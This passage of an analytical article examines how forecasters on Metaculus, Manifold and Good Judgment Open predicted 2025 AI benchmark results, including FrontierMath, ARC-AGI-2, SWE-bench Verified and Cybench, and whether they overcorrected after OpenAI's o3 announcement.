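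The rest of Metaculus's error looks like real overcorrection. By Epoch AI's measurements, the best score rose 22 points between o3 and the end of 2025, roughly the jump OpenAI had reported for o3 alone. Many forecasters had expected closer to twice that in a year.

Epoch AI's review of the survey reports that its writer made the same mistake, despite having much better access to the test. In May 2025 the writer expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and still thinks 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. One argument was that models would soon solve most of the graduate-level problems, but models don't master the difficulty levels neatly in order. The writer also admitted to giving o3 too much weight.

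A Manifold market on o3 itself shows both errors together. In April, 18 traders gave only a 6% chance that the released o3 would score under 30%, and their median forecast was about 40%. They expected the released model to do much better than the version OpenAI had demonstrated in December. The creator resolved the market to "less than 30%".

Faulty problems may also have held scores down. Traders early in 2025 assumed an error rate of about 10%, but Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of problems. Some forecasts that look like overcorrections may therefore have been reasonable estimates of the models' ability, made without knowing how many problems were faulty. Measuring this effect would require rescoring the 2025 models on the corrected problems.

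### The harder ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, after o3 had come close to solving the first version. Most of that progress did not carry over to the new puzzles. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the released o3 scored about 3% in April, compared with 60% for the average person.

Most of the forecasts were about the prize contest, which had an open-source rule and limited computing to about $50. Manifold traders were too optimistic about it. In an undated copy of Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* with 29 traders, the expected winning score was 41.5%, and the 20–30% bracket had a 23% chance. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03%, at about the 13th percentile of that forecast.

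The chance of a winning score of 50% or more was 38% in the earliest copy that lists it, when the bracket market had 15 traders. It fell to 16%, then to 6% in a later copy. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved No on 5 December. One trader commented there that a linked market had risen above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, and that they "got owned" when the model disappointed.

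These prices weren't very consistent either. When the separate market put the chance of a score of 50% or more at 16%, the brackets for those scores added up to about 25%.

Larger or later crowds were more cautious. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) asked 124 forecasters what the top score on the contest's public leaderboard would be at the end of August. Their median was 24% when forecasting closed on 1 August, and they gave less than a 9% chance to anything above 30%. That leaderboard used different puzzles from the final ranking, so the match between their median and the winner's 24.03% is partly luck.

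Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved* (2025) opened in July and drew 17 forecasters. When it closed in early November, they gave a 54% probability to the correct range, 20% up to 30%, and 28% to the next range up. The site's crowd had done far worse a year earlier, giving the correct range 2%. Summed over all the ranges, the Brier score was about 0.31, compared with 1.85 the year before.

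The forecasts had improved, but so had the question, which unlike the 2024 version linked to the contest rules and stated that a disqualified entry's score wouldn't count. The final forecast also came when the contest was nearly over, so it doesn't show that this crowd would have avoided Manifold's optimism in the spring.

AI systems scored much higher outside the contest, but they cost more to run than NVARC's 20 cents a puzzle. ARC Prize's December review lists 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model it had verified, at $2.20 a puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54% at about $30 a puzzle by wrapping Google's Gemini 3 Pro in software that repeatedly checks and revises its answers. A trader on Manifold later reported 54.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, at $15.72 a puzzle.

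The rules explain most of the apparent overcorrection on ARC-AGI-2. As a forecast for the best AI at any price, the expected score of 41.5% was about 13 points too low. Traders who bet on 50% would have been right about AI and still lost, and the early comments show that some of them didn't yet know the big companies' models were ineligible. Those who knew the rules overestimated what an open system could do on a tiny budget.

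Few people seem to have forecast the score that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The closest forecast is a probability shown in a Manifold sidebar, which gave a 4% chance that a model would score 70% within three months of the test's release, and none did. Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* was also low, at 8%, and nobody claimed the prize.

General reasoning may also have improved less than the 54% suggests. ARC Prize suspects that companies have trained their models on a lot of ARC data, intentionally or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or colours. A forecaster thinking only about general ability would have missed this source of progress. By mid-2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the best score to reach 96.5% before 2027.

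### SWE-bench, Cybench and the other survey questions

If o3 had made forecasters too optimistic about AI in general, they should have overestimated results on other tests too. The AI Digest survey covered several, and Metaculus ran the same questions. The AI Digest medians mix answers from before and after o3, but the figures in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* are from February 2025, when forecasters already knew about o3.

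| Question for the end of 2025 | Survey median | Metaculus, February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 89.3% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 62% | 70.3% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $16.3 billion | $30.4 billion |

Metaculus forecasters were too high on three questions and too low on three, which is evidence against a general overcorrection, although each question had only 8 to 15 forecasters, probably many of them the same people. They were especially wrong about revenue, which was nearly double their forecast.

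SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from open-source Python projects. Survey respondents' median forecast of 88% was 7 points too high, and again they had started from an inflated score. OpenAI had announced 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues didn't count it because o3 had five attempts at each problem. The best eligible score at the end of December was 62%. The median forecast was 16 points above o3's announced score, and the same gain from 62% would have given 78%, slightly below the result.

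That calculation oversimplifies, since some respondents started from an even older figure of 55% and others didn't add a gain at all. The latter argued that scores rise quickly once a test is mostly solved, so they forecast a score near the ceiling of about 90%. Epoch AI found that the models it had run had collectively solved 87% of the problems at least once, so a single model would have needed to beat that combined total to reach the survey's median. The inflated starting figure is still the likelier main cause, because 71.7% made the ceiling look close.

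On Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, the survey median was 20 points too low. This time the starting score was too low. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. Adding the missing 10 points to the median gives 72% and halves the error.

Respondents' reasoning explains some of the rest. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would bring more scrutiny. Others called the test hard without extrapolating the existing trend. The seven traders on the cash version of Manifold's *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* did better in February, when their median was in the 75% to 85% bracket, but a crowd that small could easily have been lucky.

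Forecasts were too high on FrontierMath and SWE-bench and too low on Cybench, and so were the starting scores. Revenue forecasts were also too low, as was their starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. But a current figure would have helped respondents only a little, because the companies' revenue then grew 4.8-fold in a year, and those who explained their forecasts mostly expected it to double or triple.

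The survey's most bullish respondents didn't do clearly worse than the rest, although one would expect them to if overcorrection had been widespread. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts. Their average score was −0.014, against +0.059 for those with later dates. That difference could easily be due to chance, since scores on the leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2.

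The AI Futures Project judged the pooled survey forecasts "about right on benchmarks". Among its staff, Jonas Vollmer's score suffered most from overestimating progress on SWE-bench, and two colleagues' scores suffered most from overestimating it on RE-Bench. All three still ranked highly overall, partly because they had expected faster progress than most forecasters on Cybench.

Forecasters may also have overcorrected on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across many subjects. In August 2025, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) had a median of 64.6% for the best score before 2026, with a lower quartile of 50.6%. According to Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), the record on the test makers' own table was only 38.3% in February 2026. The error is almost the same size as on FrontierMath.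 However, the correct figure could be higher if Metaculus also accepts scores that companies report for models with search or other tools.
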